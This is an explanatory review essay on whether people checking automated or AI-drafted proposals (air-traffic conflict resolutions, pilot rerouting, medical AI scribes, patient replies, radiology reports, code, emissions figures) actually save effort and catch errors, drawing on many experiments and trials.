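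In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, Gomez, Martin and colleagues (2013) analysed the ratings of workload, situation awareness and acceptability that controllers gave after each run. The ratings matched the researchers' predictions at three of the stages, but not at the one they called "Moderate", which came third.

At this stage, half of the aircraft could receive new routes electronically, by data link. When the system detected a conflict, controllers could ask the algorithm for a solution and then send it, but they still had to deal with each conflict themselves. At the most automated stage, the software took over most of this work.

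The mix of aircraft may have made things harder. If the equipment was spread at random, both aircraft had a data link in a quarter of conflicts, neither did in another quarter, and only one did in the remaining half. In that half, the choice of which aircraft to move also determined whether the controller could send the route electronically or had to read it out over the radio. A controller might reject a safe proposal because it moved the aircraft without a data link, and would then have spent time both checking the proposal and finding a new solution.

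This would also explain why the interactive mode worked so well in the 2007 study, where every aircraft had a data link and the controllers had no other tasks. Partial automation may reduce workload when the person can use nearly every proposal, and increase it when the person must keep switching between two ways of working. But the Moderate stage changed both the aircraft's equipment and the controllers' tools, so we can't tell from the ratings which change mattered.

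### Pilots and the picture outside

NASA also gave the algorithm's proposals to pilots, who might one day take over some of the responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues, 2009) examined how checking proposals affected what pilots knew about the traffic around them. Seventeen airline pilots took part, but the researchers excluded five from the analysis because they had so much trouble learning the display and its tools. The results therefore describe only pilots who had mastered the equipment.

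Each pilot resolved 48 conflicts, 16 in each of three modes, in traffic three times as dense as normal. In the manual mode, the pilot drew a new route with a tool that showed whether the route was free of conflicts. In the interactive mode, the pilot could accept the algorithm's proposal or modify it with the same tool. In the automated mode, the pilot reviewed the proposal but had to carry it out unchanged. The pilots had up to 90 seconds for each conflict.

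The traffic then froze, and the pilots answered three questions about it while they could still see the display. Some questions were about simple facts, such as the aircraft's current heading, while others required some reasoning, such as how much longer the aircraft would take to reach the next waypoint on the new route. The researchers measured response time as well as accuracy, because a pilot who knows the answer, or where to find it, should reply faster.

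| Mode | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 72% | 18.2 seconds |
| Interactive | 69% | 19.6 seconds |
| Automated | 73% | 27.2 seconds |

Pilots' accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree between modes, which is unsurprising because they could look up many of the answers. But they took about nine seconds longer to answer in the automated mode than in the manual mode, and they answered as quickly in the manual mode as in the interactive one. Dao and colleagues had expected the effort of solving conflicts by hand to make pilots less aware of other traffic than they were in the aided modes. They concluded that staying actively involved had helped the pilots.

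Pilots correctly answered 58% of questions about what would happen next, compared with 78% of those about the past or present, and this gap appeared in all three modes. Dao and colleagues suggest that the 90-second limit kept pilots focused on the immediate conflict. Pilots who check only that the proposed route is clear now could miss a problem further along it.

Another possible explanation for the slow answers in the automated mode is that every pilot did that mode first and was less used to the display. To test this, Dao and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the automated block. Average answer times were 26.1 and 26.8 seconds, so the pilots had not become faster with practice.

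The test is inconclusive because the researchers trained the pilots to use the route-drawing tool after the automated block and before the other two. That training may have taught the pilots where to find things on the display, and comparing two halves of an earlier block could not detect this. The comparison between the manual and interactive modes is more reliable, because half of the pilots did the manual mode first and half did the interactive mode first. It showed no loss of awareness from checking proposals, although twelve pilots are too few to rule out a small one.

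The automated mode also gave pilots little reason to check the proposal, since they had to carry it out regardless. The slower answers may therefore be due more to having no say than to receiving a proposal, and pilots who could refuse might have paid more attention.

### Safe proposals that pilots did not want

Ligda, Johnson and colleagues report in *Pilot Confidence with ATC Automation using Cockpit Situation Display Tools* that the same twelve pilots rated 115 of the 384 proposals (30%) as marginal, poor or unacceptable. A "marginal" rating meant the pilot would probably contact air traffic control to look for something better.

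The simulation had no uncertainty about where aircraft would go, so none of these proposals contained an error in predicting the traffic. The pilots mostly objected that a feasible solution was not the best one. Of 117 comments that the researchers classified, 57 concerned efficiency and 23 a personal preference, such as a turn over a climb. Another 26 concerned safety, and 11 concerned comfort or the severity of the manoeuvre.

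When pilots reject proposals, the extra work can cancel the time that checking saves. If they rejected 30% of proposals, and redoing a case took as long as solving it from scratch, checking would have to take less than 70% as long as solving to save any time. The total time lost could be greater, because a pilot who contacts air traffic control also takes up a controller's time.

The controllers in the 2007 study had no dissatisfied pilots to deal with, because the simulated aircraft almost always accepted new routes automatically. It is uncertain how often real pilots would object. Homola and colleagues report that the pilots in NASA's 2008 experiment found 95% of the routes they received acceptable, compared with the 70% that the twelve pilots rated good or excellent.

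Nine of the twelve pilots wanted more than 90 seconds for some conflicts, and most said the extra time would have led them to consider more alternatives. One said, "I just went with the first one that worked." Under time pressure, this pilot settled for a feasible route and spent little effort comparing alternatives, so a proposal would save little of that effort.

After the experiment, Ligda and colleagues asked the pilots how comfortable they would be with different ways of using the automation. If a controller reviewed each proposal before the pilot did, and the pilot had the display's tools for checking it, 92% said they would be comfortable. The share fell to 67% with only the controller's review, 42% with only the tools, and 17% with neither. The arrangement pilots were most comfortable with would therefore have a controller check every proposal, although NASA had designed the automation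 to relieve controllers of work.

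## Do AI drafts save effort in medicine and software?

Language models now draft much of the text that doctors and programmers used to write themselves, such as consultation notes, replies to patients, radiology reports and code changes. A person then checks, edits and signs off the draft. NASA's algorithm tested every manoeuvre before a controller saw it, but few comparable tests exist for a medical note, so the doctor who signs it is often the only check on its accuracy.

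### Trials of AI scribes

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor reviews, edits and approves. Without a scribe, doctors type or dictate the note, often starting from a template. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, cite an earlier study in which physicians spent 49% of their office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients.

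Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Over two months, Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group's average also fell, by 18 seconds, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so a before-and-after comparison of Nabla users alone would have overstated the scribe's effect.

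Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the average includes many visits without a drafted note. If Nabla's net saving of 23 seconds came entirely from visits where physicians used it, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per drafted note.

The second trial, in Wisconsin and one other state, gave 66 practitioners an AI scribe called Abridge at different times, in random order, so that most could be compared with and without it. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Consultant360's summary of the trial, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, gives the effects on time.

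| Scribe | Time spent on notes | Felt burden |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla (Lukac and colleagues) | 9.5% less per note than the control group | Task load 31.7 points lower on a 400-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance |
| DAX (Lukac and colleagues) | No significant difference | Task load 39.9 points lower |
| Abridge (Consultant360) | About 22 minutes less per day | Exhaustion and disengagement 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |

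DAX users felt less burdened although they saved no measurable time. In Wisconsin, practitioners also seemed to work half an hour less per day outside working hours, but when Afshar and Baumann left out the top 3% of observations, the effect shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant. The saving in time on notes held up in a similar test.

### Why the work feels lighter than the clock suggests

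Correcting a note may be less tiring than composing one while listening to a patient. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. With a scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3, and clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the time instead of 70%. The total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians apparently used the time they saved to attend to the patient, which could make their day feel easier.

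Larger studies of routine use also show small savings. Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* describes an analysis of 902 physicians and over 1.6 million visits in the Boston area. Physicians spent 1.2 fewer minutes on notes per visit after enrolling, and frequent users saved 2.5 minutes. However, their after-hours documentation did not decrease, and they saw no more patients. Rebecca Mishuris, who worked on another large comparison, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such savings are unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout.

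People also tend to overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians reported saving hours per week outside clinic hours, while computer logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes per day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The logs covered only frequent users, who had the most to gain, so the true gap between reported and actual savings may be wider.

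Some of the relief could come from enthusiasm, since doctors know whether they have a scribe and those who volunteer for a pilot probably expect to like it. Gong and colleagues pooled studies of scribes and found less time pressure and effort on the NASA-TLX, but each of these results came from two studies of early adopters who had volunteered. The pooled effect on documentation time was not significant. None of the 21 studies in the review used a validated measure of the burden of checking.

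The largest reported drop in workload is also among the least reliable. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall of 40 points out of 100 on three NASA-TLX scales after 14 emergency departments introduced an AI scribe. Of 329 clinicians, only 25 answered the survey beforehand and 15 afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people.

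### What was the draft compared with?

Kashiouris and colleagues also found that clinicians spent about as long editing AI drafts as editing their own. The timing started only once a first draft existed, so it excluded the time clinicians spent writing or dictating their own drafts. The result is therefore compatible with AI drafts saving time overall.

In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Arens, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), four physicians corrected AI drafts of the summary in an eye clinic's letters. Correcting a draft took an average of 54 seconds, compared with an estimated 110 seconds for writing a summary. The researchers estimated the writing time by dividing the length of the original summary by the physician's typing speed. The estimate therefore excludes time for working out what to say, and including it would increase the saving.

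The corrected drafts were shorter than the original summaries, averaging 352 characters against 501, which reduces the estimated saving. Typing 352 characters at the same speed would take about 77 seconds, so the draft would save about 23 seconds plus any thinking time it spared. The shorter text may be an improvement, or it may lack something. Arens and colleagues suggest that the original writers knew things that were not in the rest of the letter, which neither the model nor a physician checking its draft against the letter could supply.

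Correcting a bad draft can also take longer than writing from scratch. One correction took more than eight minutes, while the longest estimated writing time was under four and a half minutes. In 43% of their ratings, the physicians did not even "mostly agree" that the uncorrected draft was medically correct. The drafts came from a GPT-3-generation model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so newer models may need fewer corrections.

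An AI draft can save time for a doctor who used to type notes but slow down one who had a human scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study in which emergency physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital may still prefer the AI scribe because it is cheaper.

Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, randomly assigned 13 instructors at Yale to write feedback themselves or to edit AI drafts based on what they had said aloud. Workload on the NASA-TLX averaged 47.1 for those who wrote unaided and 54.3 for those who edited. The difference was not significant, and with so few instructors, the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in workload to a large increase.

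The edited drafts were longer (a median of about 313 words instead of 46) and scored higher on a checklist of good feedback (a median of 3 out of 5 instead of 2). The drafts may therefore have improved the instructors' feedback without reducing their effort. If the instructors had wanted only 46 words, writing them might have been quicker than checking a draft of 313 words.

### What remains in the signed note?

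The two main kinds of error in AI drafts are hallucinations, which are additions with no basis in the conversation, and omissions of relevant information. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, puts hallucinations at 1.47% of sentences in the note and omissions at 3.45% of sentences in the transcript. Reviewers judged that 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

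Omissions matter more than they appear to from these percentages, because a conversation has many more sentences than the note about it. If a 150-sentence consultation produced a 30-sentence note, the draft would contain an average of 0.2 major hallucinations and 0.9 major omissions at the same rates. Omissions are also harder to catch. A doctor can question a sentence that looks wrong, but has to remember the conversation to notice that the draft doesn't mention the patient's breathlessness.

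In a study cited by O'Kane and colleagues, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those drafts transcribed a doctor's dictation, so a mistake was often a word that made no sense, whereas a language model's mistakes read as fluently as the rest of the note.

In the feedback trial, Talwalkar and colleagues checked 117 statements in eight AI drafts against the transcripts. Eight statements misrepresented what had happened, and two described events that had not happened. When the instructors edited the drafts, they corrected seven of the eight misrepresentations but neither of the invented events, even though they had been in the room. Ten errors are too few to show that people generally miss invented events.

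Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which nurses recorded only half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud, and a comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians but added more irrelevant or false information. But *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes a test of 11 AI scribes on five standardised visits, in which human notes were more thorough, better organised and more useful. A writer in a test may take more care than a doctor with a full waiting room, which might explain part of the disagreement.

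The randomised trials do not settle the question. UCLA physicians reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, but they could report only the errors they noticed. One mild safety event also occurred. In Wisconsin, professional coders found that AI-assisted notes matched the billing diagnosis better than human-written ones (6.87 versus 5.94 out of 10), but a note can support the right billing code and still give the wrong dose. Afshar and Baumann also report high average scores for accuracy and thoroughness, but give no separate scores for notes that practitioners wrote unaided.

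A missed error can spread after the doctor signs the note. Sorin and Klang point out that other clinicians copy from notes, and that referrals, prescriptions and further AI summaries draw on them. A wrong dose in one note may reappear in the next medication list, and the person checking that list has no memory of the original conversation.

### Replies to patients

Doctors have less to gain from a draft when they answer patients' electronic messages, because many replies are short. The doctor must read the patient's message either way, and a draft adds a second text to read.

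*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians at UC San Diego with and without drafts. Physicians with drafts spent 21.8% more time reading and wrote 17.9% longer replies, but their reply time did not change. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant change in time at Stanford, where clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts. Their average task-load score still fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. As with scribes, clinicians felt less burdened without a significant change in time.

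Longer replies may serve patients better, but they also contain more claims to check. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had cancer doctors assess GPT-4's draft replies to simulated questions. In 7.1% of assessments, the doctor judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, usually because it understated how urgently the patient needed care.

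In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) planted errors in four AI-drafted replies to patients and gave them to 20 practising primary care doctors in a simulated inbox. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

If doctors also missed two-thirds of the dangerous drafts that Chen and colleagues describe, nearly 5% of replies would go out with a serious flaw. That figure combines two simulations with different kinds of error, so it illustrates the risk rather than estimating what happens in clinics. Doctors writing alone make mistakes too, but their error rate would have to be high for these drafts to be safer than no drafts. The studies of reading and reply time show little sign of time savings to offset the risk.

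### Radiology reports

A radiologist examines an image and dictates a report on it. An AI draft can replace much of the dictation, and the radiologist can check it against the image already on the screen.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, examined nearly 24,000 X-ray reports at Northwestern Medicine, half of them written with AI drafts. Reports with drafts took 160 seconds on average, about 15% less than the 189 seconds for reports without them. Other radiologists who reviewed a sample of the reports found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the scribe trials provide, because it compares both time and quality with an unaided baseline. However, the researchers did not assign the drafts at random.

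In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three radiologists simulated AI drafts for 20 chest CT scans and planted errors in half of the drafts. Reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no significant difference in clinically important errors. This is encouraging because the drafts saved time even though half of them contained errors. But with only three readers and 20 scans, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors.

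Other imaging tools don't necessarily reduce workload. Gong and colleagues found mixed effects and some increases in workload from diagnostic AI, though they rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. For example, software that marked suspicious areas on prostate scans improved diagnosis without reducing radiologists' workload. Radiologists using such a tool have more to look at and still have to write the report, whereas a draft report saves them some of the writing.

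### Experienced programmers and their own code

In the best-known trial in software, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one.

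The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their estimates of the time saved were unreliable, as were those of the physicians who reported saving hours.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time prompting the AI, waiting, and reading code they mostly discarded. They also knew their projects well enough that they could often write the code quickly themselves. Both facts make it harder for checking to meet the earlier condition for saving time.

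These results are dated because the developers mostly used AI models from early 2025. METR began a new experiment later that year and described it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now appeared to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% faster, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown.

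METR considers the new data weak and thinks it probably understates AI's benefit. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks. As people come to depend on a tool, it becomes harder to recruit participants who are willing to work without it.

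Time per task also leaves out what happens when a team produces more code than it can review. He and colleagues (2026) express this worry in the title of their paper, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Suppose a developer can carefully review four changes a day. If an agent writes ten a day, the developer must let six wait, review all ten less carefully, or accept some unread. The last two options would look like a productivity gain until the defects appeared. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested often missed hidden defects even without such a backlog.

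### Handing over a step or the whole task

How much of a task people hand over also seems to matter. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people doing computer-based tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. Those who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results.

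People who hand over one step know what it is for and what a good result looks like, so they can spot a problem before building on it. When they receive a finished product instead, they have to reconstruct the choices behind it, and an early mistake may affect everything that follows. But the participants chose how to use AI, and they may have handed over whole tasks that they found difficult or lacked the skill to do. They might have been slow at those tasks anyway.

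The clinical results partly fit this explanation. A scribe drafts the entire note, but the doctor has just had the conversation and made the medical decisions, so the scribe takes over only the writing. The radiologist still reads the image. Both can check a draft against something they already know or can see. A drafted reply to a patient may also contain the medical judgement, such as whether a symptom can wait until next week. Checking that properly means opening the record and thinking the case through, which is most of the work of answering.

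People who know the subject well do not always save time by using AI drafts, as METR's first trial shows, because their knowledge speeds up solving as well as checking. Drafts seem most useful to people who know what the result should say but would take a long time to write it. When a reply takes a minute to write, even a good draft can save little time, and a doctor may have to skip the check to save any.

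## How often do people accept flawed proposals or reject sound ones?

Doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, but they might also have made mistakes in replies they wrote themselves, so that rate doesn't show how much the drafts increased errors. An experiment with airline pilots, published in 1994, tested the effect of a computer's proposals more directly by giving the same problems to pilots with and without them.

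### A route between two thunderstorms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights already in the air. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. The software showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and it calculated the fuel use and arrival time of any route they entered.

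The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. In the sketching version, pilots drew every route themselves. In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. In the automatic version, the computer showed a route from the start, and pilots could accept it or use the other tools to find a different one.

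All 30 pilots solved the same four problems in the same order, and only the third had a poor proposal. A flight from Cyenne to San Antonio had scattered thunderstorms ahead, some reaching 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The automatic version proposed an eastern route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain but ran between two large, severe storms that could have grown and merged. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it classed the gap between the storms as safe.

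A better route led west. The same software would suggest it to any pilot who allowed light turbulence and light rain instead of none.

Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a proposal and one of the ten who drew their own route. If this is treated as a test of checking, pilots with the automatic version had a detection rate of 60%. But since one pilot in ten chose the eastern route without a proposal, the proposal probably accounts for only about three of the four poor choices.

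Pilots accepted the poor route even after working out alternatives themselves. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. Several of them generated the western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then chose the computer's route without considering that the forecast around it could be wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

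In an earlier report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that four times as many pilots accepted a poor plan with one version of the software as with the other. The counts were four and one, in groups of ten. If the version made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 30% of the time. Each pilot also saw only one poor proposal, after two sound ones, which may have made the pilots with the automatic version more trusting.

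The other problems show what the proposals were good for. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who made each choice.

| Version | Problem 1: took the computer's route, close to the storm | Problem 2: took the more efficient northern route | Problem 3: took the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| On request | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Automatic | 9 | 10 | 4 |

In the second problem, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or to the south. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, a route that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. The computer's calculations included the wind, so pilots who followed its proposal got the better route whether or not they had checked the wind.

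The automatic proposals prevented slightly more mistakes in the second problem than they caused in the third, but the mistakes were not equally serious. Eight extra minutes in the air cost money, while flying between two growing storms endangers the passengers. The two results also can't be added up to judge the tool as a whole, because the researchers chose the third problem knowing that the proposal would be poor.

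The first problem had no wrong answer. All 30 pilots went north of a storm, but most of those who drew their own routes stayed further away from it. Because they had to plan one leg at a time, they zoomed in where the shorter route turned close to the storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map and found it acceptable. Layton and colleagues did not foresee this difference when they designed the problem, and remark that they had made the same oversight as their pilots.

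The fourth problem had far fewer possible routes, and the three groups made similar choices. A third of the pilots accepted a slightly longer flight to stay clear of a storm moving north-east, and most of the rest took the shorter route. This suggests that proposals influence people most when there are too many alternatives to go through.

The team then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded from both groups, in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, that giving people a recommendation early in their own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. Dispatchers work at desks and have more time than pilots, so the effect does not seem to depend on the pressures of the cockpit.

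### Approving what the automation is about to do

Layton's pilots could see the whole route they were judging, but pilots who approve an action by the aircraft's own automation often have to predict what it will do. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter (2001), in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. The automation proposed a way to carry out each instruction, which the pilot could accept or refuse.

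Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction set goals that could not both be met. In others, the instruction was fine but the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, particularly under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped.

Pilots did worse at detecting conflicts in how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Suppose a pilot enters a new runway and the computer also deletes an altitude limit later in the descent. The pilot sees that the new runway is there and approves. Nothing in the pilot's request gives a reason to check the altitude limit. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

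This is direct evidence that management by consent can fail even when the person checks the proposal. It provides no evidence about false rejections, because every descent contained a conflict and a pilot could not err by being suspicious.

### Checking figures from company reports

A much larger experiment included both sound and flawed proposals. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in the same task. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure for one year and one category of emissions, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Only the last seven tables counted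 towards the results, and four of the suggestions for them were wrong and three were right.

Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as numbers with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to another year or category. When the error broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31%, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. Participants could catch the first two kinds just by comparing the suggestion with the table, but to catch the third they had to understand what the figure meant.

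Participants also rejected a sound suggestion 79% of the time. The suggestion was a correct figure from a BlackBerry table, but it looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity by two methods.

Participants judged about 67% of the suggestions correctly, only about 10 percentage points more than the 57% they would have scored by marking every suggestion as wrong. If the four flawed suggestions included one of each kind of error (counting a wrong year and a wrong category as separate kinds), participants caught about two-thirds of them and must have rejected about a third of the sound ones, mostly because of BlackBerry.

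One measure of how well people tell flawed proposals from sound ones is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, or d − f in the notation used earlier. Someone who rejects proposals at random scores zero, however many they reject, and someone who never makes a mistake scores 100 points. The crowdworkers scored roughly 33 points on this estimate. The measure helps distinguish changes to the work that make people better at telling the two apart from changes that only make them more or less willing to reject.

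#### The cost of saying no

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions overall, accepting more wrong figures but rejecting fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

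The extra step therefore seems to have made people less willing to reject, with little effect on how well they could judge. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the added effort and recommend having one group flag errors and another correct them. False rejections may also have fallen because people who had to supply the right figure looked for it and sometimes found that the AI's figure was correct.

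Whether the extra step does harm depends on how many proposals are flawed. Suppose it lowers the detection rate from 70% to 66% and the false rejection rate from 36% to 30% (these numbers are invented). In the experiment, where most suggestions were wrong, the two effects would roughly cancel. If only 5% of proposals were flawed, then out of 1,000 proposals people would miss 17 flaws instead of 15, and would reject 285 sound proposals instead of 342. The step would then do more good than harm unless missing a flaw were more than about 28 times as harmful as rejecting a sound proposal. A missed flaw could easily be that harmful in a switching action on the grid, but may not be in a database figure.

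#### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. In the maze experiments described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more. Those experiments paid for each correct answer, while Beck and colleagues paid 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of participants, which is worth 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning. A bonus also can't help people who don't know what a valid figure looks like.

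The researchers also made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This had no clear effect on how people judged the remaining seven. Participants may have judged each table afresh, as Beck and colleagues suggest. They may also have missed some of the early errors and so had less reason to become suspicious.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics caught more errors but also tended to reject more correct figures.

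Sceptics may not be better checkers in general. Four in seven suggestions in the experiment were wrong, which favoured sceptical participants. If one in twenty were wrong, the sceptics' extra false rejections could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught. The researchers also did not assign participants' attitudes, so another trait that goes along with scepticism might explain the difference.

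Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without AI, which they list as a limitation. People who don't understand the rules for a valid figure would probably have picked some wrong ones on their own.

### When the AI gets worse

The crowdworkers did their ten tables in one sitting. In longer use, a system that was reliable when people learned to work with it may get worse, for instance because its input data have changed. A randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians would notice the decline. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

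In the trial, researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said it had.

The physicians did much better on individual cases than these last figures suggest. The AI was always wrong in the final block, so they must have rejected its answer in at least 58% of cases to reach an accuracy of 58%. Many of them overruled the AI more often than not without concluding that it had changed, and a hospital that relied on them to report a failing system would have heard from only one in eight.

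The first block also provides evidence that physicians rejected correct answers. The AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians only 81%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. They must have rejected at least 10% of the AI's right answers even if they corrected none of its mistakes, and about 16% if they corrected half of them. A review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics cites, similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

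Physicians who had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer did not perform better. In the final block, they were right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Researchers often propose this requirement as a remedy for over-reliance.

That result is surprising, since an AI that is always wrong should do less harm to someone who has already made up their mind. But in the final block the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display, which may have confused physicians' first impressions. Neely gives neither a margin of error for the difference nor an accuracy for physicians working without AI, and each group can have had only about 24 members. More than a third of the physicians were still in training. The researchers describe their findings as initial evidence. Few real systems would fail as abruptly as this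 one did.

### Sound proposals that people turn down

Rejecting a sound proposal is harder to study than accepting a flawed one, because researchers can plant an error more easily than they can establish that nobody should object to a proposal.

In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks like They Think?*, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst (2014) recorded how air traffic controllers resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. They later showed the same controllers similar-looking traffic with advisories that appeared to come from automation. Some advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, disguised so that the controller would not recognise it. Others replayed a colleague's different solution.

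Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they still rejected some of their own. They had once judged those solutions good enough to use, so poor quality is unlikely to explain the rejections. Controllers may have distrusted the automation, or they may have been inconsistent, since a person may choose different solutions to the same problem at different times when several are good. If inconsistency is the reason, controllers would reject some proposals even from a tool that copied them perfectly.

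Records of real use are harder to interpret because an acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well people check. Alaska Airlines tried out Flyways, a program that suggests better routes to dispatchers, for six months from mid-2020, and the dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Aerospace America. If every suggestion was sound, they wrongly rejected 68% of them. But they made no mistakes if all the suggestions they rejected were flawed and all those they accepted were sound.

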